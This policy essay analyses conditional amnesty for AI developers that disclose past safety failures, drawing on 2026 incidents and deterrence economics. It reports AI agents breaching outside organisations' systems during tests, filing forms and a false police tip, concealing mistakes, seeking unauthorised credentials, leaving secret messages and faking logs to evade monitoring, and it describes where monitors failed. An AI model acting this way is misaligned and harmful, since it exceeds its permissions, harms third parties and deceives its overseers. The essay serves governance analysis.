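# Conditional amnesty for AI developers that disclose past safety failures

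## What conditional amnesty is, and how AI safety failures have come to light

A conditional amnesty is an authority's promise to cancel or reduce the penalties for past conduct, on the condition that the person or company fully discloses that conduct and meets the authority's other conditions. Competition regulators offer this to members of price-fixing cartels, and South Africa offered it to people who had committed political crimes under apartheid. In artificial intelligence, the offer would go to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It would cover safety lapses, meaning past failures in developing or testing a system that created or revealed a danger, whether or not anyone was harmed.

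The argument for conditional amnesty starts from the legal risk of disclosing a failure. A frank account describes what broke, when the engineers learned of it and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that people need this information to prevent the next failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor can also use it to prove what the company knew. A developer that fears legal action may therefore decide to say nothing. An amnesty might change that decision, but with some loss of deterrence, fairness to companies that behaved well, and compensation for victims.

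### Neighbouring arrangements

Several legal devices resemble a conditional amnesty but serve a different purpose. In a hypothetical case, a developer finds in March that one of its models entered a hospital's records system during testing the previous autumn, and nobody outside the company knows.

A safe harbor would not help this developer. It protects a company from liability if the company meets stated conditions, and it usually covers only future conduct. For example, a company that isolates its test machines to a certain standard would not be liable for an intrusion next year. That would encourage the developer to run better tests, but it would not encourage it to disclose what happened at the hospital. Blanket immunity would cover the hospital case without requiring anything in exchange, so the hospital might never learn that another company's software had been in its files.

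An authority that offers an amnesty publishes its terms in advance, for companies it does not yet suspect. A pardon goes to a particular offender, normally for an offence the authorities already know about, and whoever grants it need not require an account of the facts. A settlement comes after an investigator has found the offence and the two sides are negotiating how to close the case.

Like an amnesty, a mandatory reporting duty is meant to get developers to disclose failures, but it does so by punishing silence. The developer in the hospital case would have to report the intrusion and could still be punished for it. A government can have both policies, but a developer that misses the reporting deadline commits a second violation. If the amnesty covers only the intrusion, the developer still has a good reason to stay silent.

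### The parts of a scheme

Whoever drafts a conditional amnesty has to settle seven things.

1. Which conduct qualifies. US agencies supplied one possible vocabulary in October 2026, in guidance on AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. As Hoefer describes it, a "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator had set, even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss stops short of that but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. An amnesty restricted to lapses that hurt someone would pass over many of these events.
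2. A cutoff date, after which conduct no longer qualifies. Without one, a company could take a risk today and plan to confess it tomorrow.
3. A window for applying. If the offer never closes, a company can wait to see whether anyone finds out.
4. What the applicant must disclose, and to whom. The federal guidance asks developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and analyse the root cause, which would make a reasonable minimum. A scheme must also say whether the victims and the public get the account, or only the authority.
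5. A check on the account. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one arrangement of this kind. The company gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, whom it allowed to share confidential information. The first agreement ran for eight weeks.
6. The benefit. An authority might cancel a fine, reduce it, or promise not to prosecute, and it can promise only what is in its power.
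7. Loss of the benefit for lying. The terms have to separate a false account from one that is honest and wrong, which turns out to be a live problem in the AI record.

### How the failures of 2026 came to light

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, discovered the best-known case when it noticed an intrusion into its systems in July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an anomaly-detection system that uses language models to sort security alerts. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own AI agents had carried out the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had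 not connected its evaluation with the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of the year's incidents, reports that an internal OpenAI team had observed problematic behaviour in late May and raised it, but got no adequate response.

OpenAI's announcement prompted a competitor, Anthropic, to begin reviewing 141,006 stored test runs two days later, on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organisations. The company notified those organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. It managed to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. The intrusions would probably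 still be unknown if Anthropic had not searched for them.

The July report also had two errors that matter for any test of full disclosure. It omitted a fourth intrusion, from January, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It also described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, partly because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September the company had concluded that this reasoning was biased, and that it should not have based such strong claims on what a model wrote about its own beliefs. Anthropic blames the errors on its hurry to disclose, and nothing suggests bad faith. An amnesty that withdrew its benefit for any omission or error would therefore have punished a company for publishing within a week. But if every later correction were excused, applicants could leave out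 the worst part and claim to discover it later.

In October, Anthropic disclosed more failures in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), including models submitting sensitive forms on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) adds details that Anthropic left out. A model under test had filed one visa application with the State Department in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Another model had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and in early October told the police, who complained about the delay. White House officials responded to the disclosures by saying that notification was "not optional", but did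 not say what would happen to a company that stayed silent.

Some failures came to light because an outside party ran the test. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, saw agents take unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and it reported the incidents on 4 August. Such actions occurred in nine of AISI's 43 runs with one Anthropic model, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The Meta case is the least documented. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions that a Meta model hacked a real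 company during a safety test.

OpenAI also has a case that outsiders exposed. On 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts that AI agents had left on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

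OpenAI published the promised framework on 16 September and disclosed six more incidents. Models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, uploaded files to public sites, and passed messages between training runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed these behaviours in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, date the earliest incident to October 2025. Both accounts can be true only if OpenAI noticed that incident months after it happened.

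Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, and an employee who is overruled by colleagues can take the case to senior leadership. OpenAI commits to publishing within six business days when a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 when it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which will generally involve third parties, take longer, and Fried and Sabin report no fixed limit for them. The deadlines are voluntary, and OpenAI decides which category each case falls into.

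| Case | When it happened | When the public learned | Who found it | Legal consequence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face | 10–12 July 2026 | 16 July (victim), 21 July (OpenAI) | Victim | Report to law enforcement; inquiry by the EU's AI Office | Lemieux and Abouzeid; Fischer and Presta |
| Anthropic, three intrusions during tests | From April 2026 | 30 July | Developer | No known penalty | Anthropic |
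| Anthropic, fourth intrusion | January 2026 | 9 September | Developer | No known penalty | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, 20 visa applications | May and August 2026 | 9 October | Developer | White House demand for remediation; no known penalty | Curi and colleagues |
| Anthropic, false police tip | July 2026 | 9 October | Developer | As above | Hoefer |
| UK AISI tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models | 25–28 July 2026 | 4 August | Government | No known penalty | Lemieux and Abouzeid |
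| Meta, intrusion during a safety test | Unclear | By September 2026 | Unclear | No known penalty | The Next Web |
| Google, three companies breached in a test | Unclear | Nearly two months late | Unclear | No known penalty | Fischer and Presta |
| OpenAI, posts on a German wiki | Before September 2026 | 4 September | Outside researchers, though OpenAI already knew | No known penalty | SiliconANGLE; The Next Web |
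| OpenAI, six incidents in training and testing | From October 2025 | 16 September | Developer | No known penalty | Fried and Sabin |
| OpenAI, breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Unclear | By late September 2026 | Developer | No known penalty; public apology | Fischer and Presta |

Developers found most of these cases, as one would expect, since the evidence is on their own machines. The table lists few legal consequences. Fischer and Presta judge that no such breakout has clearly met the definitions in US state reporting laws. Much of this disclosure was therefore voluntary, and companies made it without any promise of leniency. An amnesty should be credited only with what it would add to the failures that companies, victims and researchers were already reporting.

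### The dark figure

Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for crimes that never reach the official statistics. AI safety also has a dark figure, because a lapse enters the record only if someone notices it and someone then discloses it. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who coded 18 incidents, call their data "disclosure-selected" and say it cannot show how common such behaviour is.

The few available rates differ widely. The UK institute found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Anthropic's first search found them in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The gap is weak evidence about the models because the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, while Anthropic's total included every run in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet.

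AI companies have measured gaps in their own monitoring. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model wrote itself instructions to conceal mistakes. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, a monitor that covered 20 percent of samples caught this six weeks later. Partial coverage like this is more likely to miss rare problems, even serious ones, than frequent ones. If the monitor picks samples at random and recognises every problem it sees, it has a one-in-five chance of catching something that happens once. For something that happens in ten samples, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI has since said that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

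The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a wider gap at Anthropic, where safety classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms contractors use to rate its models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so no flagged messages reached a reviewer. The raw transcripts survive, but their contents will remain unknown until someone reads them.

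Searching old transcripts can also miss incidents. After its first scan missed the January intrusion, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, to a Claude model for review. The company found no further case as severe as the four it already had. But such a filter finds only what its designers thought to look for, and the reviewing model can be misled. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, they missed the worst of the July incidents because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions in real time caught it reliably. The visa applications and the police tip, which Anthropic considers much less severe, came to light only in late September, after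 the wider search.

Reading a model's reasoning may also be getting less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations of its newer model Astra found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour.

### Failures a company hides and failures it has never looked for

A developer can disclose only the failures it knows about. Suppose it has had 100 failures, knows about 40 and has made 10 public. An amnesty that worked perfectly could lead it to disclose the other 30 it knows about. The 60 it doesn't know about would remain undisclosed, and the public might mistake the longer record for a complete one.

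In some of the 2026 cases, a company knew about a failure and kept quiet. OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the wiki for weeks. The company took a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal, then wrote to a general public inbox, and later apologised for waiting until its investigation was complete. Google stayed silent for nearly two months. These were delays more than cover-ups, but the table can't show how common cover-ups are, because it leaves out any company that has hidden a failure successfully. Those companies are the ones an amnesty can reach directly, and nobody knows how many there are.

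In the other cases, the company did not know about the failure. Anthropic was unaware of its four intrusions until a rival's embarrassment prompted it to search, so an offer of leniency in June could not have led it to disclose them.

In some cases between these two, an employee has noticed a problem but the company has not taken it in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's own technical account, that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, which leaves open whether OpenAI "knew" in June. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, has raised the same issue with Anthropic, asking whether anyone there or at its testing partner observed anomalies before 23 July, whether anyone kept network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. An amnesty scheme needs a rule for whose knowledge counts as the company's.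 If one engineer's knowledge counts, an application can be false even though the people who wrote it acted in good faith and never heard from that engineer, but if only executives' knowledge counts, they have an incentive to avoid being told about problems.

An amnesty could still encourage companies to look for undiscovered failures. A company that expects punishment for whatever it finds has a reason not to look, and leniency would weaken that reason. But leniency would not fund the search or supply records that nobody kept. A stronger version would require applicants to search for failures and to state which transcripts they had examined, how they had examined them, and what share of their models' activity their monitors had covered.

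The application window would have to allow for the time developers take to discover failures. Anthropic took about two months to detect the police tip, more than four to find the first visa application, and about seven to find the January intrusion. A six-month window that opened on 1 February 2026 would have closed before Anthropic discovered the January intrusion.

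## When a company gains by confessing

The developer in the hospital case knows about an intrusion that nobody outside the company has noticed. It can disclose the intrusion or say nothing and hope nobody finds out. A simple model compares the developer's likely losses from each choice.

If the company conceals the lapse, it pays only if someone finds out. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that the lapse comes to light without a confession. On discovery the company would face an official penalty F, private damages D to the hospital and its patients, a loss R of reputation and business, and an extra penalty S for the concealment. On average, concealment therefore costs p(F + D + R + S). A company that confesses avoids S but pays F, D and R with certainty, minus whatever the amnesty forgives. It gains by confessing when

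(F + D + R) − amount forgiven < p(F + D + R + S).

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $10m, D is $60m, R is $30m, S is zero and p is 0.2. The expected cost of concealment is 0.2 × $100m, or $20m. Even if the authority waives the whole fine, confession costs $60m + $30m, or $90m, so the company stays silent.

Waiving the fine alone would change that decision only if 100p exceeded 90, which means a detection probability above 0.9. A government could instead punish concealment more heavily, but with p still at 0.2, S would have to exceed $350m, 35 times the original fine. If the government also raised p to 0.5, S would only have to exceed $80m.

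The authority could also forgive more. The table keeps S at zero.

| What the company no longer has to pay | Cost of confessing | Confession is cheaper if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100m | Never |
| The fine | $90m | 0.9 |
| The fine and half the damages | $60m | 0.6 |
| The fine and all the damages | $30m | 0.3 |

At p = 0.2, even the last offer fails, because the company would still lose $30m of business. No authority can waive that loss, although confessing might reduce it. If customers punished a confession half as harshly as an exposure, R would fall to $15m, and a company that owed no fine or damages would confess.

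The make-up of the $100m matters as much as its size. If it had consisted of a $90m fine, $5m in damages and $5m in lost business, waiving the fine would have cut the cost of confession to $10m, below the $20m expected cost of silence. An amnesty copied from a field with large fines and few lawsuits could therefore fail in one with small fines and many lawsuits.

### What companies say they weigh

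Nobody has measured p for AI safety lapses, but *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of frauds at large listed companies come to light in normal times. The estimate uses the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen, which brought extra scrutiny to its former clients and exposed frauds that might have stayed hidden. At p = 1/3, the example company would expect to pay $33m if it stayed silent. That is just enough for the offer covering the fine and all the damages to work, but far too little for a waiver of the fine alone.

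Companies appear to make this comparison. The law firm White & Case (2025) surveyed 265 people, many of them in legal and compliance roles, about reporting corporate misconduct to the US Justice Department. Among those whose companies had decided against reporting, 49 percent said they feared the costs would outweigh the benefits, 47 percent cited the length and cost of the investigation that would follow, and 32 percent were willing to accept the smaller credit available for cooperating if the department came to them first.

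The last two answers point to costs missing from the formula. Suppose cooperating with an investigation costs $5m. A company that confesses always pays this, while one that conceals pays it one time in five, so concealing becomes $4m more attractive on average.

Reducing fines for companies that cooperate only after being caught also weakens the incentive to confess. Under the department's 2023 policy, these companies could get up to half off their fine. In the example with the $90m fine, the full discount lowers the expected cost of silence from $20m to $11m, against $10m for confessing. When the $5m investigation is included on both sides, silence is cheaper, at $12m against $15m.

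Confessing may also change the damages a company pays, since plaintiffs can use a full confession as evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, describes companies burying forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and cites evidence of this from cyber insurance. Some companies may therefore avoid writing down the facts that an amnesty would require them to disclose.

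### Charging for a confession

Reducing the penalty for offenders who confess could lower the expected penalty for committing the offence. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how to avoid this by charging an offender who confesses about as much as they would expect to pay if they stayed silent.

Suppose 100 companies could each save money by skipping a required safety test. The authority inspects 20 of them at random, at $1m per inspection, and an inspection always shows whether the company ran the test. A company caught skipping it pays $100m. Skipping therefore has an expected cost of $20m, and only companies that would save at least that much do it. If there are 30 such companies, the authority spends $20m on inspections and catches six of them on average.

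Now the authority offers to charge $20m to any company that confesses. Confessing leaves the 30 offenders no worse off, and a charge slightly below $20m would give them a reason to do it. Skipping the test still costs about $20m, so the same companies skip it and deterrence is unchanged. But the authority no longer has to inspect those 30. It inspects one in five of the other 70, which takes 14 inspections and saves $6m. It collects the same amount on average, since 30 payments of $20m equal six payments of $100m.

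The authority must keep inspecting after the confessions arrive. If it stopped, p would fall to zero and no company would have a reason to confess. It should discount the penalty by 1 − p, or 80 percent here, rather than forgive all of it. Full forgiveness would remove the expected penalty of $20m that deterred the other 70 companies, and this danger grows if companies expect another amnesty.

Kaplow and Shavell's result depends on the authority setting the whole sanction. In the hospital example, their rule sets the cost of confessing at about $20m, so the authority would have to remove $80m from the bill. An authority that controls only the fine can waive at most $10m. The theory supports large discounts for confession but gives little support to a scheme that waives a small fine and leaves the lawsuits in place.

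The basic model also assumes that offenders care only about average cost, inspections make no mistakes, and confessions cost nothing to process. Kaplow and Shavell relax each assumption. If companies dislike risk, self-reporting looks even better, because a certain payment replaces a gamble. Mistaken inspections also increase its advantage. Processing costs reduce it, because the authority must handle every confession instead of only the cases it would have caught. In the example of the 100 companies, self-reporting saves money only if handling each payment costs less than $250,000. Checking a frontier developer's account of a failure could easily cost more than that, although inspecting a developer would also cost far more than $1m.

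A harder problem is that companies differ in how likely they are to be caught, and they often know it. Suppose one company puts its own chance at 0.5 and another at 0.05. If being caught would cost either of them $100m, silence costs the first $50m on average and the second $5m. If confessing costs $20m, the first company saves $30m on average by confessing, while the second does better to stay silent. The offer therefore tends to bring in lapses that were likely to surface anyway and to miss the best-hidden ones. Kaplow and Shavell mention offenders who know they are unlikely to be caught as one reason why people fail to report in practice. Others underestimate the risk of punishment or do not realise that they have broken a rule.

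The savings are larger when the authority already knows about the harm but not who caused it, as when Hugging Face reported its breach, because one confession then ends the search. Kaplow and Shavell would give a large discount to someone who confesses while investigators have little evidence, and a small one once they have a good case.

### Earlier repairs, and reasons to wait

Disclosure can also stop ongoing harm. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) studies environmental violations that a company can clean up afterwards. In its model, companies that report always carry out worthwhile repairs, while companies that conceal do so only when caught.

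Suppose the intrusion exposed hospital passwords, and replacing them would cost $2m but prevent $15m of further harm. If the developer conceals the intrusion and p is 0.2, the passwords are replaced one time in five. A confession makes replacement certain, so society's expected gain is 0.8 × ($15m − $2m), or $10.4m, plus any saving on inspections. Innes also finds that self-reporting lets the government set stiffer penalties for companies that stay silent, at no extra cost, and so achieve the same deterrence with less enforcement.

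But some companies fix problems without reporting them. In the White & Case survey, 48 percent of those that considered reporting but decided against it said they had investigated and fixed the problem anyway. The share was 80 percent among the companies with the highest revenue and 32 percent among those with the lowest. A developer can repair its own test environment without telling anyone, but it would have to tell a hospital in order to replace the hospital's passwords, so the gain that Innes describes should be greatest for lapses that reached someone else's systems.

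A company that intends to confess may still put it off. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models a company that decides in each period whether to report or stay silent. In one example, the company has a 40 percent chance of being caught in each period and can halve its fine by reporting. It could report in the second period, but it makes more money by waiting until the third. When the fine is only a quarter as large, it plans to wait until the eighth, though it has a 97 percent chance of being caught before then. The company in the model keeps profiting from misconduct while it waits. A developer with a single past intrusion does not, so it has less to gain from delay, but without a closing date for applications it may see no reason to hurry.

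Delay also gives others more time to find the lapse. If the chance of discovery were 10 percent a year, the cumulative chance would reach 41 percent after five years but would pass 90 percent only after 22. The law firm Steptoe argues that the risk is growing because AI helps regulators and whistleblowers find old misconduct in financial and trade records. Steptoe sells advice on these decisions, but its argument is plausible for AI developers, whose stored transcripts can be searched again with better tools. The risk of discovery also gives developers a reason to store less, unless the law requires them to keep records.

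### Executives with something to lose

The discussion so far has treated the company as a single decision-maker. In practice, a few executives decide whether to disclose a safety failure, and they may be responsible for it.

Under the offer that covers the fine and the damages, a company that confesses still loses $15m of business, but confession is $5m cheaper for it than silence. But if the executive who approved the test would lose $5m in pay and future earnings once the lapse became public, confession makes that loss certain, while silence leaves a one-in-five chance of it, an expected loss of $1m. On average, the executive is $4m better off if the company stays quiet.

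Something close to this happened at Uber, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025). In 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Uber over a 2014 data breach, hackers broke in again by a similar method. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, had testified to the FTC about the company's encryption, and the new breach showed that some of the data was unencrypted. His team knew that the news would "play very badly based on previous assertions". Sullivan and his colleagues had the hackers sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as security research, and Uber paid them $100,000. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him about the breach but falsely said that no data had been downloaded. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

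Sullivan and Khosrowshahi worked for the same company but made opposite decisions about disclosure. Disclosure would have contradicted what Sullivan had told a regulator, while Khosrowshahi had no part in the original failure. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that people who were not involved in the lapse should decide whether to apply for an amnesty. OpenAI's framework lets an overruled employee appeal to senior leadership, but that does not solve the problem if senior leaders have something to hide.

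The law can also punish executives personally for concealment. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and concealing a felony, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that he received three years' probation. Fortune (2022) reported that this was believed to be the first criminal prosecution of an executive over a data breach, so few executives can have expected it. In the example, with a one-in-five chance of discovery, confession would be the better choice only if the executive considered the personal penalty for concealment worse than losing $20m.

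Admati and colleagues point out that companies can weaken such threats by promising to cover an executive's legal costs and fines, or by offering more shares to make up for the risk. Delaware law excludes deliberate crimes from this protection, but only after a judgment that can no longer be appealed, which rarely happens. An executive protected this way has less to fear from a confession and will tend to follow the company's interest. That helps if the amnesty makes confessing better for the company than staying silent. Otherwise, threatening the executive will do little.

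Some leniency policies make the conflict worse. A 2015 Justice Department memo gave companies credit for cooperating only if they disclosed all misconduct by individuals. Under such a rule, an executive who decides that the company should confess may have to give prosecutors evidence against himself.

### Whether the promise will hold

A company cannot take back a confession, so it has to trust the offer before it speaks. Suppose the authority promises to remove the fine and the damages, but the promise could fail because a prosecutor finds that the company broke a condition or a court refuses to block the lawsuits. A company that confesses loses $15m if the promise holds and $85m if it fails. Staying silent has an expected loss of $20m, so the company should confess only if it is more than about 93 percent sure that the promise will hold.

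The Justice Department has spent a decade trying to reduce this doubt. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes. Before 2016, companies that reported foreign bribery could only hope for leniency. A pilot programme in 2016 set formal criteria. The 2023 policy gave qualifying companies a presumption that prosecutors would drop the case. Since May 2025, prosecutors "will decline to prosecute" if the company reports voluntarily, cooperates fully, fixes the problem and gives up its profits from the offence, unless there are aggravating circumstances. In March 2026 the department extended a similar policy to all corporate crime except antitrust cases.

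Several of these conditions still depend on a prosecutor's judgment. Reports must be timely, but there is no fixed deadline. One official said that most companies reporting within about six months had met the standard, while prosecutors ruled that the chemicals company Albemarle reported too late, after about nine months. A report made only to a civil regulator generally does not qualify, though prosecutors can make exceptions for good faith. An AI developer that told the wrong agency first might therefore confess without getting the benefit. Andrews and colleagues, lawyers at White & Case, conclude that deciding whether to report remains complex even under the new policy, and note that some companies still choose not to.

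Even a promise that is kept may cover only part of the risk. Uber avoided prosecution under an agreement that gave it credit for disclosing its 2016 data breach under new leadership. The Department of Justice's *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach* reports that the company admitted concealing the breach. But the agreement bound only Uber and one US Attorney's office, so every other federal, state and foreign authority remained free to act. A company in this position needs to add up the penalties those authorities could still impose.

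### One confession and several lapses

The model treats each lapse separately, but investigators examining one may find others. Suppose the developer has a second hidden intrusion with the same $100m at stake, and that confessing the first would raise the chance of someone discovering the second from 0.2 to 0.6. Concealing both costs $40m on average. Confessing only the first costs $15m under the generous offer, plus an expected $60m for the second, or $75m in all. Between these two options, the company would stay silent about both, even though it would have confessed either one if that were its only lapse.

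If the amnesty covers both lapses on the same terms, confessing everything costs $30m, so the company comes forward. A scheme should therefore let an applicant disclose all its past lapses together. It also needs a way to add any lapses discovered later, as Anthropic's fourth intrusion was.

After Uber disclosed its 2016 breach, the FTC withdrew its acceptance of a settlement over the company's 2014 breach, revised its complaint and prepared a new settlement with additional reporting obligations. A developer that has settled one case and is hiding another would have to expect the same.

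## Which penalties AI developers face and who can forgive them

The hospital example assumed a $10m fine and $60m of damages. A real developer that hid such an intrusion could owe money to a state attorney general, the European Commission, its investors and the hospital, each of which can forgive only its own claim. The developer could also face prosecution. US state fines are small, and US law does not appear to have required developers to report most of the lapses known so far, so an official offering an amnesty might have little to forgive.

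### State reporting laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

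Only large developers, those with more than $500m in annual revenue, face a penalty for missing these deadlines. The maximum is $1m per violation. Amendments cut it from $10m, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The same maximum applies to a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, or that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk without a good-faith, reasonable basis. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports but has no penalty to waive.

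New York's RAISE Act will add a second set of duties on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that bring it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), developers have 72 hours to report an incident to an office in the Department of Financial Services. This period can start before the company formally decides that an incident occurred, once it has learned facts that support a reasonable belief that one did. Engineers' warnings that managers overlook could therefore start it. The attorney general can seek up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one, down from $10m and $30m before the amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

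### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or bodily injury. Altering or stealing the weights counts too.
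2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, from one incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

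OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody has reported an injury or damage anywhere near $1bn. That rules out the first three.

It is less clear whether the fourth category applies. The statute excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and the exclusion limits only this category. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, though KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes that kind of evaluation. According to Mission Local, outside investigators found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring, but would still have to show that it materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The investigators published their findings in late August, after Snow had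 testified. A spokesperson for his office later told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The gap is partly deliberate. The Assembly's analysis notes that amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, which excludes most near misses.

A developer may not know whether it was required to report a lapse. If applying for amnesty counted as admitting that it was, applying would create a legal problem. A scheme could avoid this by letting developers disclose the facts without admitting a violation.

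### Lapses that companies never had to report

Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the intrusions by Anthropic and Meta models or the takeover of the German wiki either. Lapses that companies discovered before 2026 predate the California duty, and New York has no duty in force yet. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) finds no broad federal requirement to disclose alarming model behaviour that has not caused concrete harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Many of the 2026 failures fall into those groups.

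Developers face no penalty for failing to report such lapses, but disclosing them can still reveal other violations of SB 53. Suppose the developer in the hospital case had promised in its safety framework to isolate every test machine, and later published a statement that it was doing so. Although it had no duty to report the intrusion, it may have broken its framework and made a false statement about complying with it, each of which carries a penalty of up to $1m. An amnesty covering only late incident reports would leave the company exposed to both penalties.

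### European rules and fines

The European Union sets a lower threshold than California and much higher fines. Its AI Act imposes safety duties on companies that used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of California's figure (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). A code of practice sets out how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta declined and must show compliance in another way.

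Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reports must include an analysis of the root cause. The five-day rule could cover an intrusion that injured nobody. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident.

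The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company with sales of $20bn could be fined up to $600m, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

It is unclear whether these rules apply to a failed test. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and lawyers quoted in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) argue that this exempts testing. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans disagree, and say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If their view prevails, the Commission could impose a large penalty and reduce it for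 a company that confessed.

### Federal agencies and investors

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Merken and Scarcella explain that these could include concealing a known security weakness or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. A company with no duty to report a lapse might therefore still face a case because it had told customers that its tests were secure.

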